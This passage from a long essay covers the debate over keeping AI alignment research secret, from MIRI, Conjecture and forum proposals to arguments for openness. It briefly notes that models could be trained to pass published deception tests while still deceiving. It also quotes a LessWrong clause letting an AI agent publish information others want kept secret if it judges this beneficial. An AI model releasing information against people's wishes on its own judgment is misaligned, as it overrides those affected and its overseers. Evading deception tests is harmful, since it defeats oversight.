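Kwa proposed working in public until the team began getting impressive results, and only then going private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. A reader objected that the early steps also reveal information. Kwa agreed in theory, but answered that machine learning researchers respond to impressive papers and don't deduce everything they could from scattered hints. The proposal would fit his team, which never reached the point of going private. It would fit MIRI's worry about probability theory less well, since nobody would have called the early work on probability an impressive result in AI.

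His teammates were less critical of the secrecy. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the requirements basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He agreed that the project had failed if the standard was solving any part of alignment, and estimated that communication problems with Soares had roughly halved its speed. Hebbar was still working on a direction he said he would not have found without Soares. Barnett's view lay between Kwa's and Gillen's. He was disappointed by the results but felt he had gained an understanding of the alignment problem that people couldn't get from MIRI's public writing alone.

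Barnett's praise is also an argument against MIRI's secrecy. If MIRI's public writing does not convey its understanding of the problem, people outside its circle cannot learn it, test it or build on it.

Soares, who had only skimmed the dialogue, said it lacked context. He had never offered to be a full mentor. When Hebbar asked him to mentor the group, he was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his time. They settled on occasional attention, which neither was very happy with. Even without secrecy, this arrangement explains some of Kwa's frustrations, including the long gaps between meetings. Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's methods and the difficulty of talking to him. He thought the project would probably have done better with full access to Soares's ideas, but he was not sure.

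### From research to public argument

By the time Kwa's project ended, MIRI was already moving away from technical research. One person at MIRI later said that it put research first from about 2017 to 2020 and communication first again from about 2021. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), formally announced the change in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, but that the release of ChatGPT and other recent developments seemed to have made more people, including policymakers, willing to discuss that danger.

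MIRI has since set up a technical governance team, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. The change made MIRI much easier for outsiders to judge, because books and policy proposals have to be read to have any effect. Bourgon's reasons for the change were the shortage of time and the new public interest, which don't settle whether secrecy had been a mistake.

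### How outsiders could judge hidden work

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says MIRI's secrecy affected everyone else partly because, for years, people who became convinced that AI safety mattered and wanted to donate or find a job were likely to think of MIRI first. The post calls the secrecy understandable, but complains that in some areas of research nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried, what had failed, or why.

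Donors had a similar problem. Imagine two closed research groups that each publish two papers a year. One is making great progress in private and the other is making none. A donor who sees only the papers can't tell which is which, and reading them more carefully won't help if, as MIRI said of its own papers, they don't represent the rest of the work. The donor has to rely on the group's reputation, its own claims, or someone who has seen the private research.

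Some people were willing to wait, including one LessWrong reader who didn't mind if MIRI explained little for three or four years, so long as it eventually produced real progress and a good explanation of it. That test is reasonable for a group that does publish in the end, but it can't be used to judge a programme that stops before then, as MIRI's did in 2020.

Large funders can be in a better position because they can ask for private conversations and have staff to follow up. They also provided most of MIRI's money. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI listed for 2020. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, preferring to make its case to donors once its plans were more solid.

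When MIRI asked the public for money at the end of 2025, its secrecy again drew criticism. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and spending over several years. The reader wrote that keeping work private might be reasonable when raising money from large private donors, but was a poor way to win over the public. Even if some projects were too dangerous to describe, the reader argued, MIRI could still say how many hours they had taken, what sort of projects they were, and whether they were still going.

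Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who stressed that he was speaking for himself, replied that people were making slightly too much of the secrecy. He said MIRI had adopted closed research for fear of speeding up AI, but had a different reason for not publishing a complete list of its outputs. It wanted to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one. He added that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

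Another reader then asked which past projects had succeeded and which had failed. Sabien counted the book and MIRI's mathematical work on agents as clear successes. Both are largely public, so donors can judge them for themselves. He counted the "research push of 2020/2021" as a failure, and described it as an ambitious project that involved many people and was built on a speculative idea. He thought it had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. His dates do not quite match MIRI's account, in which the closed programme began in 2017 and was winding down by December 2020. He may have meant its last phase or an attempt to rescue it.

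A project with a one in ten chance of a huge benefit may deserve funding even though it will probably fail. To judge afterwards whether it was worth funding, a donor needs to know what the odds looked like at the start and why. Sabien said that MIRI's internal estimates of a project's chances seemed to be well calibrated, which would mean, for example, that about a fifth of the projects it gave a 20 per cent chance had worked out. MIRI could let people check this without revealing any ideas, by publishing each estimate when it was made and the outcome later. With only a few large projects in a decade, though, donors would need a very long time to tell good judgement from luck.

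## The case for restraint by the whole community

MIRI could keep its own ideas private, but it couldn't stop a researcher elsewhere from finding and posting the same ones. For secrecy to delay AI progress much, people at many organisations have to hold back. Soares made this argument to them in two short LessWrong posts in 2023, and others later asked for much more than he did.

### Soares's two requests

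Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, asked interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it gave them an understanding that could significantly advance AI capabilities. He had long publicly supported their research and still did. He guessed that they were not yet close to such an understanding, and that their field needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that if they ever learned enough to matter, they would stumble on serious capability improvements before they made anyone safer.

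Researchers who kept their work private could still discuss it with some outsiders. Soares wanted a network of people from different organisations who would promise not to use what they learned to advance AI, and who could then share freely with one another. Kwa's team at MIRI got outside criticism too late, and such a network might have provided it sooner.

It is hard to say when researchers should stop sharing their work openly. One reader's best suggestion, which leaves the timing to researchers' intuition, was to "go dark once it feels like you're really getting somewhere" and then work only with people bound by nondisclosure agreements.

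Another reader thought Soares was underestimating the harm secrecy would do. Interpretability depends partly on software, which improves when thousands of people use it, report problems and fix them. This reader would rather have AI capabilities arrive six months sooner, with every developer able to look inside a model easily, than have six more months without those tools. The disagreement depends on whether interpretability is more likely to succeed through one great insight, which a closed network might find, or through thousands of small fixes, which a closed network is poorly suited to making.

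In *Request*, posted in May 2023, Soares asked people to stop advancing the frontier of AI capabilities directly and for its own sake. He exempted alignment researchers who sometimes speed up AI as a side effect they regret. He thinks humanity has to build AGI eventually, so he wasn't asking for a permanent stop.

A reader objected that nobody would recognise themselves as the villain, because anyone can claim to regret the side effects. Soares accepted that some people who want to do capability research will find a way to call it alignment, but he thought it worth asking the many others who make no such claim. It was also unclear which jobs the request covered. A job seeker who couldn't find work in AI safety asked whether it ruled out building web pages for OpenAI, or working at a smaller and perhaps more careful company. Someone answered that making products with existing AI was fine,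 but that even building web pages was off limits at a company advancing the frontier.

The second request doesn't apply to the hypothetical researcher with the idle components, because she found her training trick by accident. The first applies if cutting the cost of training by a tenth is a significant advance, and she doesn't know whether the trick works on large models.

### Leake's argument against publishing

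A year later, Tamsin Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, dropped Soares's condition. Alignment researchers should already be keeping nearly everything about AI to themselves, by this argument:

1. It is harder to build a superintelligence that does what people want than to build just any superintelligence.
2. Far more people are working on the easier task, and they have far more money and equipment.
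3. Hardly any research helps only alignment. A design for a safe system is a few changes away from a design for an unsafe one, and people make mistakes when they carry out plans. Work that makes AI easier to understand, or more helpful, is useful to everyone who builds it.
4. Alignment researchers need to finish first, and it doesn't matter how fast they go in absolute terms. They should therefore ask whether publishing an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.
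5. It almost never does. If people who care about alignment tend to reason better, they also have less need of other people's ideas than capability researchers have.

Leake wanted alignment researchers to discuss their ideas privately with colleagues they trust, and to use LessWrong for teaching people to think clearly and for persuading capability researchers to stop.

Most of the post answers objections. Leake replied to people who say an idea is already public that some ideas are more public than others, and that nobody should spread a partly public idea even slightly further. Leake told those who say their own work has little effect that a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction. Leake conceded that there was nowhere to share research privately, and advised researchers to keep it to themselves. Leake added that anyone who found this difficult could stop thinking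 about AI and take up a video game instead.

Leake also denied that researchers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by publishing, because one researcher's silence lowers the risk a little even if everyone else keeps publishing. The claim about risk is true if the fifth step is, but the argument leaves out the researcher's career. One reader asked how newcomers were supposed to establish themselves if they never published.

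### Replies to Leake

One commenter used arithmetic to argue that Leake's second step supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher and all are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to speeding up AI, progress would rise by about a tenth. If they instead stopped publishing and this slowed safety research by half, safety would lose much more than capabilities would. Because safety researchers are outnumbered, whatever they leak adds little to capabilities research.

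Leake's test is how much safety research people finish before superintelligence arrives. If silence halves the pace of safety research, it helps by this test only if each safety researcher's publications speed up AI as much as ten capability researchers do. If silence slows safety research by only 5 per cent, it helps once those publications speed up AI about half as much as one capability researcher does. The case for restraint is therefore far stronger if researchers can still talk to one another, but in 2024 they had no good way to do so.

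Leake answered that safety research can advance capabilities far more than the size of the field would suggest. Leake's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Leake credited this method with turning OpenAI's text predictors into a product, but the commenter doubted the example.

The LessWrong user leogao questioned whether alignment researchers have much to leak. There are too many ideas about AI for anyone to try them all, so people ignore an idea unless it comes with strong evidence or a famous name. Knowledge of which ideas are correct is scarce. According to another reply, this means that someone who finds a trick that makes training cheaper, and confirms it with small or medium-sized experiments, should think again before publishing. The hypothetical researcher has confirmed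 such a trick on one small model, so she should hesitate even by her critics' standard. A researcher with an untested hunch has much less reason to hesitate.

A separate comment on Leake's post disputed the fifth step. A capability researcher can change a model and see whether its errors go down, but someone with a theory of how an AI system might come to deceive its developers has no such test, and so probably needs other people's criticism more. The objection seems right, and Leake gave no evidence that alignment researchers need criticism less.

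The first person to reply thought that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy", and asked where the line was. The reply pointed out that music generators bring money into AI and that models of how monkeys see might improve it, and asked whether Alan Turing should have withheld his work. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, defended Leake's third step in a way that avoids some of this difficulty. He argued that an AI system that does what its user wants today may still be dangerous when it is much more powerful, and that making it more useful also makes it more profitable, which pays for more powerful systems. On this view, researchers should worry about work that makes current AI easier to sell, which includes much of what people call alignment research but not most theory.

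Leake's position in the comments was milder than the title. Leake explained that the purpose was to make people consider whether to publish, because many of them posted by default and overestimated how much good it did. Researchers who judge each idea separately could accept this milder position.

### A rule of courtesy

Suppose a researcher tells a colleague in confidence about an idea she considers dangerous, and he thinks it is trivial or plainly wrong. He may feel free to post a refutation. In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, Thane Ruthenis asks people in this position not to post one.

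Ruthenis argues that researchers should keep an idea secret if the person who shared it thinks it is dangerous, even if they disagree. One researcher has roughly the right picture of the risk, Ruthenis reasons, but nobody knows which one. If everyone spreads the ideas that seem harmless to them, the dangerous ones will get out too, and researchers will learn to confide only in people who already agree with them. A commenter called this the standard policy for any secret. Ruthenis replied that people accept that a friend's personal secret belongs to the friend, but they treat a warning that an idea is dangerous as a factual claim, which they feel free to ignore if they think it is false.

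The rule does not apply to anything the listener already knew or later works out alone. Without this exception, anyone could stop others from discussing a subject, even a harmless one, by declaring it dangerous.

Another commenter feared that the rule gave everyone a veto, so that someone who heard about Alice's research would have to keep quiet if Bob, who had no part in it, thought it dangerous. Such a rule would stop almost everything. If 100 people hear of a harmless idea and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of mistakenly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one objects is 87 per cent. Letting each person decide alone is no better, because if each has the same 2 per cent chance of mistakenly judging a dangerous idea safe, the chance that at least one releases it is also 87 per cent.

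Another reader answered that only Alice can bind the listener, since he heard the idea from her, and Ruthenis confirmed that this was what he meant. The commenter who had feared a veto then restated the rule more exactly, saying that anyone told something by a person who considers it dangerous must not pass it on before the date they would otherwise have learned it. Under this rule, a listener who would have found the idea within a week anyway must keep it to himself for that week.

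This version gives nobody a general veto, but it requires the listener to estimate when he would have thought of an idea he has already heard. Ruthenis saw part of the problem, noting that a hint can steer someone's research until he finds the idea "independently". Kwa's team had the same trouble at MIRI, where members couldn't separate their own ideas from Soares's. A scrupulous listener will stay quiet for too long, while a careless one will soon decide that he would have thought of it anyway. The rule works best for a specific trick, such as leaving out part of a network early in training, and worst for a general way of thinking. It also protects bad ideas from criticism, since a listener who could refute one isn't free to do so in public.

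### Conjecture's procedure

By November 2022, Conjecture had published its internal policy for limiting the spread of ideas that could speed up AI. It did this partly so that outsiders could shame the company if it broke its own rules, and partly so that other groups could adopt similar policies and talk to it more freely.

Conjecture based its policy on a calculation about trust. If each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, it rises to 74 per cent. The company therefore kept secrets from most of its staff and gave each project one of three labels.

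| Label | Who may know | What it takes to relax the label |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named people on a written list, who may include outsiders | Every project member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organisation | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and nobody can take it back |

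Connor Leahy, who led the company, was the coordinator. He knew about every secret and private project, and he and the project's leader chose its label when work began. Any employee could ask for a project to start as a secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could give a good reason not to. Before sharing a secret with another person, a member consulted the project leader and told the rest of the group. If anyone objected, Leahy decided. The company had not yet confirmed which trusted outsiders would vote on publication, but it was considering Yudkowsky and Hubinger, among others.

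Under these rules, one worried employee can make a project secret, and one reluctant member can stop its release. If a project has five members and each has an independent one in ten chance of objecting, the group will agree only 59 per cent of the time, before anyone outside has voted. Conjecture made secrecy easier to start than to end because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. The publishing scheme that Hobbhahn and Chan proposed in 2023 is much lighter.

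Employees also could not let outsiders know that Conjecture was using, or was even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster. leogao's objection to Leake supports this rule, which might otherwise look excessive because any competitor can read the same paper. If developers have plenty of ideas and lack only the knowledge of which ones work, then learning that a capable team has chosen one helps them more than the paper does.

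Conjecture let employees say that they were working on something secret, but nothing more. Taylor remembered MIRI as stricter on this point. Anyone who asked Conjecture directly was supposed to be told that a secrecy policy existed. Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including its leaders, but it wanted staff to report accidental leaks quickly and promised to be lenient about them at first.

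The company also expected secrecy to be hard on its staff. Many were young immigrants whose friends were mostly colleagues they would normally talk to about work. The company suggested giving everyone some projects that weren't secret, and named two employees others could confide in. It warned staff against boasting to romantic partners and reminded them that online documents keep deleted text.

### What the forums offered

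Independent researchers had no such procedures. In the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the staff invited researchers to post anything they would mention to a colleague in the lab. The Forum had only 50 to 100 full members, but a newcomer's post appeared on LessWrong immediately, before reviewers decided whether to accept it to the Forum.

*publishing alignment research and exfohazards* asked LessWrong for a way to choose who could read each post. Its author wanted finer control than a single list of trusted people would allow, because a person may deserve to see one idea but not another. In the meantime, the author sent unlisted links to the few people who were trustworthy and not too awkward to message.

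Readers of Leake's post proposed similar systems in the comments. In one, approved members would have to declare each sensitive post before reading it, and the site would freeze the account of anyone who read suspiciously many. Somebody pointed out that a member could take screenshots. The freeze might catch a spy who copied hundreds of posts, but one post is enough to leak a good capability idea. Another reader offered to build an encrypted copy of the Alignment Forum, and a third replied that people lose their encryption keys.

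More recently, some researchers have worried about what AI models might learn from their posts, since developers train models on text from the web. They have suggested showing certain posts only to logged-in users, or adding a marker string that developers can use to filter a page out of their training data. A login requirement might stop an automated collector, but a capability researcher can still open an account in a minute. Supporters of these measures recommend them only for posts that people would have published anyway.

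LessWrong appears never to have had a written rule against posting capability ideas. Its guidance welcomes posts on practically any topic, and its moderators describe their approach as a kind of case law. They have firm rules against abuses such as mass downvoting. They have also said they might take down a post in an extreme and very rare case, but could usually just unlist it instead.

This restraint was a custom, and outsiders could find it hard to interpret. In July 2023 a hobbyist asked on LessWrong whether it would be dangerous to publish his program, which writes questions to test how well language models reason about cause and effect. He got some early downvotes and no explanation. In *Commentless downvoting is not a good way to fight infohazards*, he complained that he couldn't tell whether people thought the project was dangerous or just dull. He asked experienced researchers to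 review such projects privately, or at least to publish guidelines, and said that otherwise he would stop asking. A reader who shared Soares's view told him it would be ideal to show the work to a large closed group. Since no such group existed, the reader thought the hobbyist could reasonably publish, perhaps with a note asking people not to use the work to advance capabilities.

People on LessWrong were still linking to Soares's interpretability post in late 2025, but the site had not made his request a rule. In fact, one clause in its policy on AI-written text allows an AI agent to post little-known information "even if someone would prefer that it be kept secret", provided the agent has thought it through and believes that publishing will substantially improve humanity's prospects.

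By 2026 the strongest restraint on sharing was probably commercial. In *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, Tan (2026) guessed that AI companies hold alignment findings they can never release because the findings are too close to trade secrets about post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. If he is right, the companies building the most capable AI can use these findings but independent safety researchers cannot, which is nearly the opposite of what Leake wanted.

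## The case for deciding idea by idea

Some researchers who reject a general rule of silence still keep particular ideas to themselves. Hobbhahn and Chan set out this position for interpretability in April 2023. They thought there was no general answer to whether interpretability findings should be public, because it depends on how much each one helps alignment and how much it helps developers build stronger AI. Anthropic has similarly said that it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, weighs the likely safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

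### Weighing a finding

Hobbhahn and Chan gave two common reasons for publishing, that researchers need to build on one another's work and that newcomers and academics need a public record of their own. They added that authors who expect to publish check their results more carefully.

On the other side, they described three ways interpretability could help developers. First, a finding might directly improve a model, although they knew of no case where making a network easier to interpret had also made it more capable. Second, a finding might give someone else an idea. Two papers on making models more capable had cited Anthropic's study of "induction heads" (parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text) as a core motivation. Third, a tool might speed up ordinary development. An engineer who can see whether a network has learned a concept can adjust its training faster,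 and might never mention the tool in a paper.

Some safety results may need to be kept private even if they wouldn't help anyone build stronger AI. If researchers publish all their tests for deception, developers may train models to pass those tests, and the models might still deceive people in ways nobody thought to test. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore wanted to hold back some tests.

They also warned researchers not to take much comfort from a good record, because a few findings have most of the effect. If one finding in a hundred is seriously dangerous, a researcher who publishes five has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harm from any of them.

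### Who sees what, and when

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended differential publishing, in which the audience depends on the risk. They listed four audiences, from smallest to largest:

1. A few people who would benefit from a private draft and whom the author trusts to keep it confidential.
2. Readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.
3. Readers of a public preprint, the least that most academics will count as research.
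4. Readers of a conference paper, who are the most numerous and the most varied.

A finding that could advance capabilities a lot initially goes only to the first group, while one that could advance them only a little can go to everyone. Hobbhahn and Chan considered basic insights into how networks work among the riskier findings to share, because these can change how developers design or train models. They were less worried about detection methods such as probing, which checks whether a network's internal activity contains particular information. They considered it very safe to publish more evidence for a known kind of result, such as another "circuit", a group of connected parts that do one job.

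Ideas from work on the same question can differ widely in how much they could speed up AI. For example, neural networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them, which researchers call superposition. A technique for separating the overlapping concepts in one network would probably be of limited use to AI developers, but a general understanding of superposition might let them redesign language models to need a tenth of the computing power.

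The hypothetical researcher who found the idle components has results of both kinds. She can post her description of how a model tracks speakers, since it only describes one more circuit. Her observation about the idle components could change how developers train models, so she would send it to a few people first, even though it may be the result other safety researchers most need.

These categories are rough. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits long study of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model draws on, with many fundamental improvements. Much of that study may have been informal analysis of oddities in existing models, which would have looked fairly harmless on Hobbhahn and Chan's scale.

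The smallest audience is also hard to assemble. Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged that it usually leaves out newcomers. One researcher they consulted wanted the field to start using honour-based nondisclosure agreements early, because otherwise people would have to build trust near the end, when time is shortest. A commenter suggested having readers sign legal documents promising not to use the work for capabilities without permission, and preferred recruiting through invitation-only workshops because publicity also attracts capability researchers.

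### Waiting for someone else to publish

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher especially interested in neuroscience, describes declining to discuss some of his views on how AGI will work because they are all "either wrong or infohazards". The people asking sometimes protest that they work on alignment too and that his answers would help them.

Byrnes gave one critic an example to explain his refusal. Suppose he has "Secret Knowledge X", which is true and a key ingredient of AGI, and that knowing it would let the critic work out "Alignment Idea Y". Byrnes would say nothing. He argues that somebody will publish X sooner or later, and the critic can start on Y then. Meanwhile, there is plenty of other alignment work to do, including planning for each possible answer. If a company such as DeepMind discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work on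 Y, and the company can go more slowly because its competitors don't have X.

If X is false, waiting costs very little. Byrnes may stay wrong for longer, but nobody else wastes time on his mistake.

Waiting does more harm if X is true and Y takes a long time. Byrnes's own post explains why late safety work is difficult. Researchers will be under pressure to finish before someone less careful deploys AGI. They will also lack the serial time that Soares described, and new concepts can take years more to win acceptance. They may even find that the whole design is unsafe when there is no time left to start again.

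For example, suppose X will become public in six years if Byrnes says nothing, Y takes three years to work out, and developers need two years to build AGI once they have every ingredient.

- If X is the only missing ingredient, publishing it now means AGI arrives in two years. That is too soon for Y, and researchers lose six years in which they could have done other safety work. Waiting doesn't leave enough time for Y either, but it saves those six years.
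- If developers also need another ingredient that they won't find for six years, AGI is eight years away whatever Byrnes does. Publishing X now leaves plenty of time for Y, while waiting leaves too little.

Waiting therefore makes sense for the last missing ingredient but can be a serious mistake for an idea whose absence isn't delaying anyone. In both cases, telling the person working on Y in private would be better still, if it stayed secret. Byrnes mentions this option in passing, but he may not know the person well, or the person may plan to publish, and he thinks secrets may be "a giant awful mess" that he would rather not impose on anyone. His rule also depends on somebody else publishing X in time, and whether anyone would is disputed.

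Like leogao, Byrnes thinks the danger of an idea depends partly on who shares it. An unknown person who correctly announces the next big change in AI probably does no harm, but the same claim might be dangerous if a leading researcher made it in a keynote, or if anyone released working code with it.

### Choosing work that is safe to share

Vanessa Kosoy tries to make the decision before she has anything to publish. MIRI funded her research, but its secrecy policy did not directly affect her. She wrote in 2019 that she made the vast majority of her work public because she didn't pursue lines of research she expected to increase risk. The work she kept private was mostly early ideas she never developed.

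Two of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted held similar views. Casper thought people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and Nanda thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish it.

Kosoy's approach avoids a lot of agonising later, but she does deliberately what Soares worried MIRI's researchers were doing by reflex. She may also miss insights that alignment needs, and her approach doesn't help someone who stumbles on a capability idea in an ordinary safety project.

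Kosoy (2020), in *Needed*, observed that people sometimes discover what a result implies only after they have it, and that dangerous knowledge can still do good if it is contained. She thought researchers shouldn't have to decide alone what to do with such knowledge, and she knew of no organisations that were comparing their policies. She asked alignment researchers to agree on guidelines for what to publish, whom to ask for advice, and how to test a new algorithm safely. She expected people to publish most results as long as no single group was likely to build safe AGI by itself.

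One reader suggested publishing a result only if it offers more alignment progress per unit of capability progress than the rest of the world's research will. Kosoy pointed out that this is too lenient for a group whose usual work has a much better ratio than the rest of the world's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rest of the world produces one unit of alignment progress for every ten of capability, and a careful group adds one of each. Together they produce two units of alignment for every eleven of capability, a ratio of about 0.18. A result from the group with a ratio of 0.15 would pass the reader's test, since the rest of the world's ratio is 0.10, but publishing it would still do harm. It would bring AGI closer, and the group and the rest of the world would have made more alignment progress in the lost time than the result provides.

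Kosoy also proposed judging a result by how much of a missing ingredient for AGI it supplies, how close it is to practical use, and how surprising it is. But she thought that a list of the missing ingredients might itself be dangerous, and that secret guidelines would be hard to debate.

Another reader doubted that any policy written in advance could cover new insights, since these are almost by definition surprising. They preferred options between secrecy and full publicity, such as releasing a paper under a pseudonym or without promoting it. Someone replied that software that compares writing styles might later identify the author. A different commenter wanted the wider machine learning community to have a say in the guidelines, but Kosoy answered that this was the community she wanted to keep ideas from.

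She didn't get her policy. One researcher who welcomed her post admitted to having "just been winging it" and asked for a list of trusted people who would give advice in confidence. When Conjecture published its internal rules in July 2022, it said that very few forum posts had tried to turn the discussion into something people could follow. That November, Roman Leventov was still asking LessWrong what the best current policy was.

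### Fatigue and self-interest

Without shared guidelines, researchers have to make these judgements alone and repeatedly, which can be exhausting. Nanda thought that tracing every indirect effect of a result was too hard and too paralysing to be worthwhile. He suggested asking only whether the result would directly help a capability researcher without improving anyone's understanding of networks. This test is much quicker to apply, but it would easily have cleared probability theory for sharing. Hobbhahn and Chan advised people who were unsure to ask someone more senior, and told beginners working without a mentor not to worry much about their first project.

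Researchers also have a personal interest in publishing, because it can advance their careers. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group of people working on similar topics. So a researcher who feels she must reach a much larger audience should ask how much of the benefit would go to her personally. Casper thought that only people who stand to gain nothing from risky work should do it.

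That standard is difficult for employees of AI companies to meet. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, two readers guessed at how freely Anthropic's interpretability researchers could choose their work. One suspected that they felt pressure to produce work that excited their colleagues, and that the most exciting work was usually connected to making models more capable. The other thought the team chose its own research almost freely.

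Self-interest can also make people too cautious. A commenter in the same discussion thought LessWrong rewarded caution about capabilities too much. Someone who wants to impress readers there may do better by hinting at a dangerous idea than by publishing a dull one.

### When the least cautious person decides

Unselfish people can still do harm if each of them decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, somebody will take the step more often than is good, because one person who overestimates its value is enough. Common examples include leaking weapons secrets and releasing rabbits in Australia. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this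 to an auction, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much.

Suppose five researchers independently find the same idea, and publishing it would do one unit of harm overall. Each estimates the value of publishing with a random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one unit) and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Each has a 16 per cent chance of publishing by mistake, so the chance that at least one does is 58 per cent. With ten researchers it is 82 per cent.

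Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite problem. If the idea would do one unit of good, five researchers who must all agree will publish it only 42 per cent of the time. A majority vote works far better in both cases, releasing the harmful idea 3 per cent of the time and the good one 97 per cent. These figures hold only if the researchers' errors are independent. Alignment researchers read many of the same posts and probably make many of the same mistakes, so a real vote would help less.

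A reply to Kosoy's post recommended that researchers at least consult a few senior colleagues, so that the decision would rest with the least cautious organisation rather than the least cautious person. In the same model, if the ten researchers belong to two organisations of five and each organisation votes, the chance that a harmful idea gets out falls from 82 per cent to about 6 per cent. But the reply warned that organisations might then become defensive about sharing anything, including results that matter for safety.

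Bostrom and colleagues went further and argued for a "principle of conformity", under which people give weight to the group's judgement before acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support this principle, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. That is a good reason not to defer to a group routinely, but a weaker reason to skip asking a few colleagues before publishing a post that nobody can take back.

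Asking for advice also carries a risk. If only the hypothetical researcher knows about the idle components, nobody else can release the idea. Once she sends a draft to five colleagues, any of the six could release it, unless the others accept a rule like Ruthenis's and leave the decision to her. But if hundreds of people are about to notice the same thing, one of them will almost certainly publish it, and her silence will achieve little.

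The curse therefore matters most when a handful of people have the same idea and could agree on what to do. But if they all keep quiet, they don't know about one another. In October 2024 a LessWrong user asked whether there was a known way to find others who had come across the same potential infohazard without revealing it to the public.

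## The case for openness by default

Researchers who would publish by default don't usually deny that some ideas are dangerous, but they argue that secrecy does a lot of damage to safety research and very little to AI companies. Beren Millidge made this case in an essay on his website in August 2023. He had accepted the need for secrecy when he entered the field but changed his mind after seeing how it worked, much as Kwa did at MIRI.

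Millidge was head of research at Conjecture from September 2022 to May 2023, managing four full-time researchers and two interns who worked mostly on interpretability. He arrived about two months after the company published its secrecy procedure, so he had a close view of a strict system. But his essay doesn't mention Conjecture, and it describes general patterns rather than particular incidents. After Conjecture, he helped found Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and in July 2023 Zyphra, an AI developer he now describes as "an open superintelligence company". He therefore had a commercial interest in open research by the time he wrote the essay.

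### Ideas that nobody can criticise

If researchers hide an idea, they lose criticism from outsiders, who might know that somebody tried it years ago or notice an obvious flaw. Millidge argued that even a good critic often can't tell whether an idea will work without an experiment, because machine learning is full of clever ideas that failed and silly-sounding ones that worked. Alignment researchers seldom run these experiments, since careful tests are slow and fiddly and their colleagues may look down on anyone who works on capabilities. Millidge had often heard people call an idea very dangerous and later found that it was old and had mixed results.

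Millidge thought status makes this worse. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea implies that they are clever enough to have thought of it and responsible enough to keep quiet. If the idea is worthless, nobody finds out. He compared this to a market without short selling, where prices stay too high because investors can't bet that they will fall. He also offered an analogy he admitted was highly uncharitable: a party of socialist intellectuals who all say they have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to use them.

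This explains why people might exaggerate, but Millidge gave no figures on how often they do. An organisation can also reduce the reward for exaggerating. An employee who followed Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* and never volunteered that they were keeping a secret would get little credit from outsiders. One LessWrong reader suggested calling dangerous ideas "trade secrets" when talking to people who think it arrogant to claim to have one. The term doesn't suggest genius, because plenty of ordinary companies have trade secrets.

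Secrecy can also keep researchers from learning about work that is already public. Millidge wrote that people sometimes avoided sharing published machine learning papers for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, which left alignment researchers knowing less about current AI. Conjecture's rule against revealing an interest in published training techniques had a similar effect, because an employee who followed it couldn't easily ask an outside expert whether a technique was any good.

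### Who will have the insights

Millidge had two objections to the usual answer to the lack of feedback, which is a trusted group whose members can discuss everything with one another. He expected such a group to be swamped with requests to judge ideas, and he thought it very unlikely that the people the field trusts today will produce most of the insights it needs. Albert Einstein made some of his great discoveries while he was a patent clerk in Switzerland. If the physicists of the time had shared their work only among professors at a few elite universities, he would have had little to build on.

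Millidge accepted that some researchers achieve far more than others. As an invented example, suppose a field has 20 insiders and 400 outsiders, and each insider produces five times as many insights as each outsider. The outsiders still produce four fifths of the total. Millidge's own example was AlexNet, a neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 drew many people into the subject. If only those who were already experts in 2012 had learned about later advances, almost everyone who has contributed since would have been shut out.

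Several LessWrong readers rejected this picture of science. One argued that a few central ideas matter most, and that small groups find them before many others work out the consequences. Another gave the example of Claude Shannon, who largely created information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information. A third thought alignment was more like a single engineering project than a field of science, and so needed only the facts useful to it. Small groups do finish large projects, such as compilers and game engines.

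If these readers are right, counting insights is misleading, because one insight may be worth more than all the rest. But the example of Einstein is still a problem for secrecy. Even if only three people will ever have the crucial ideas, a trusted group helps only if it includes those people or can recognise them in time.

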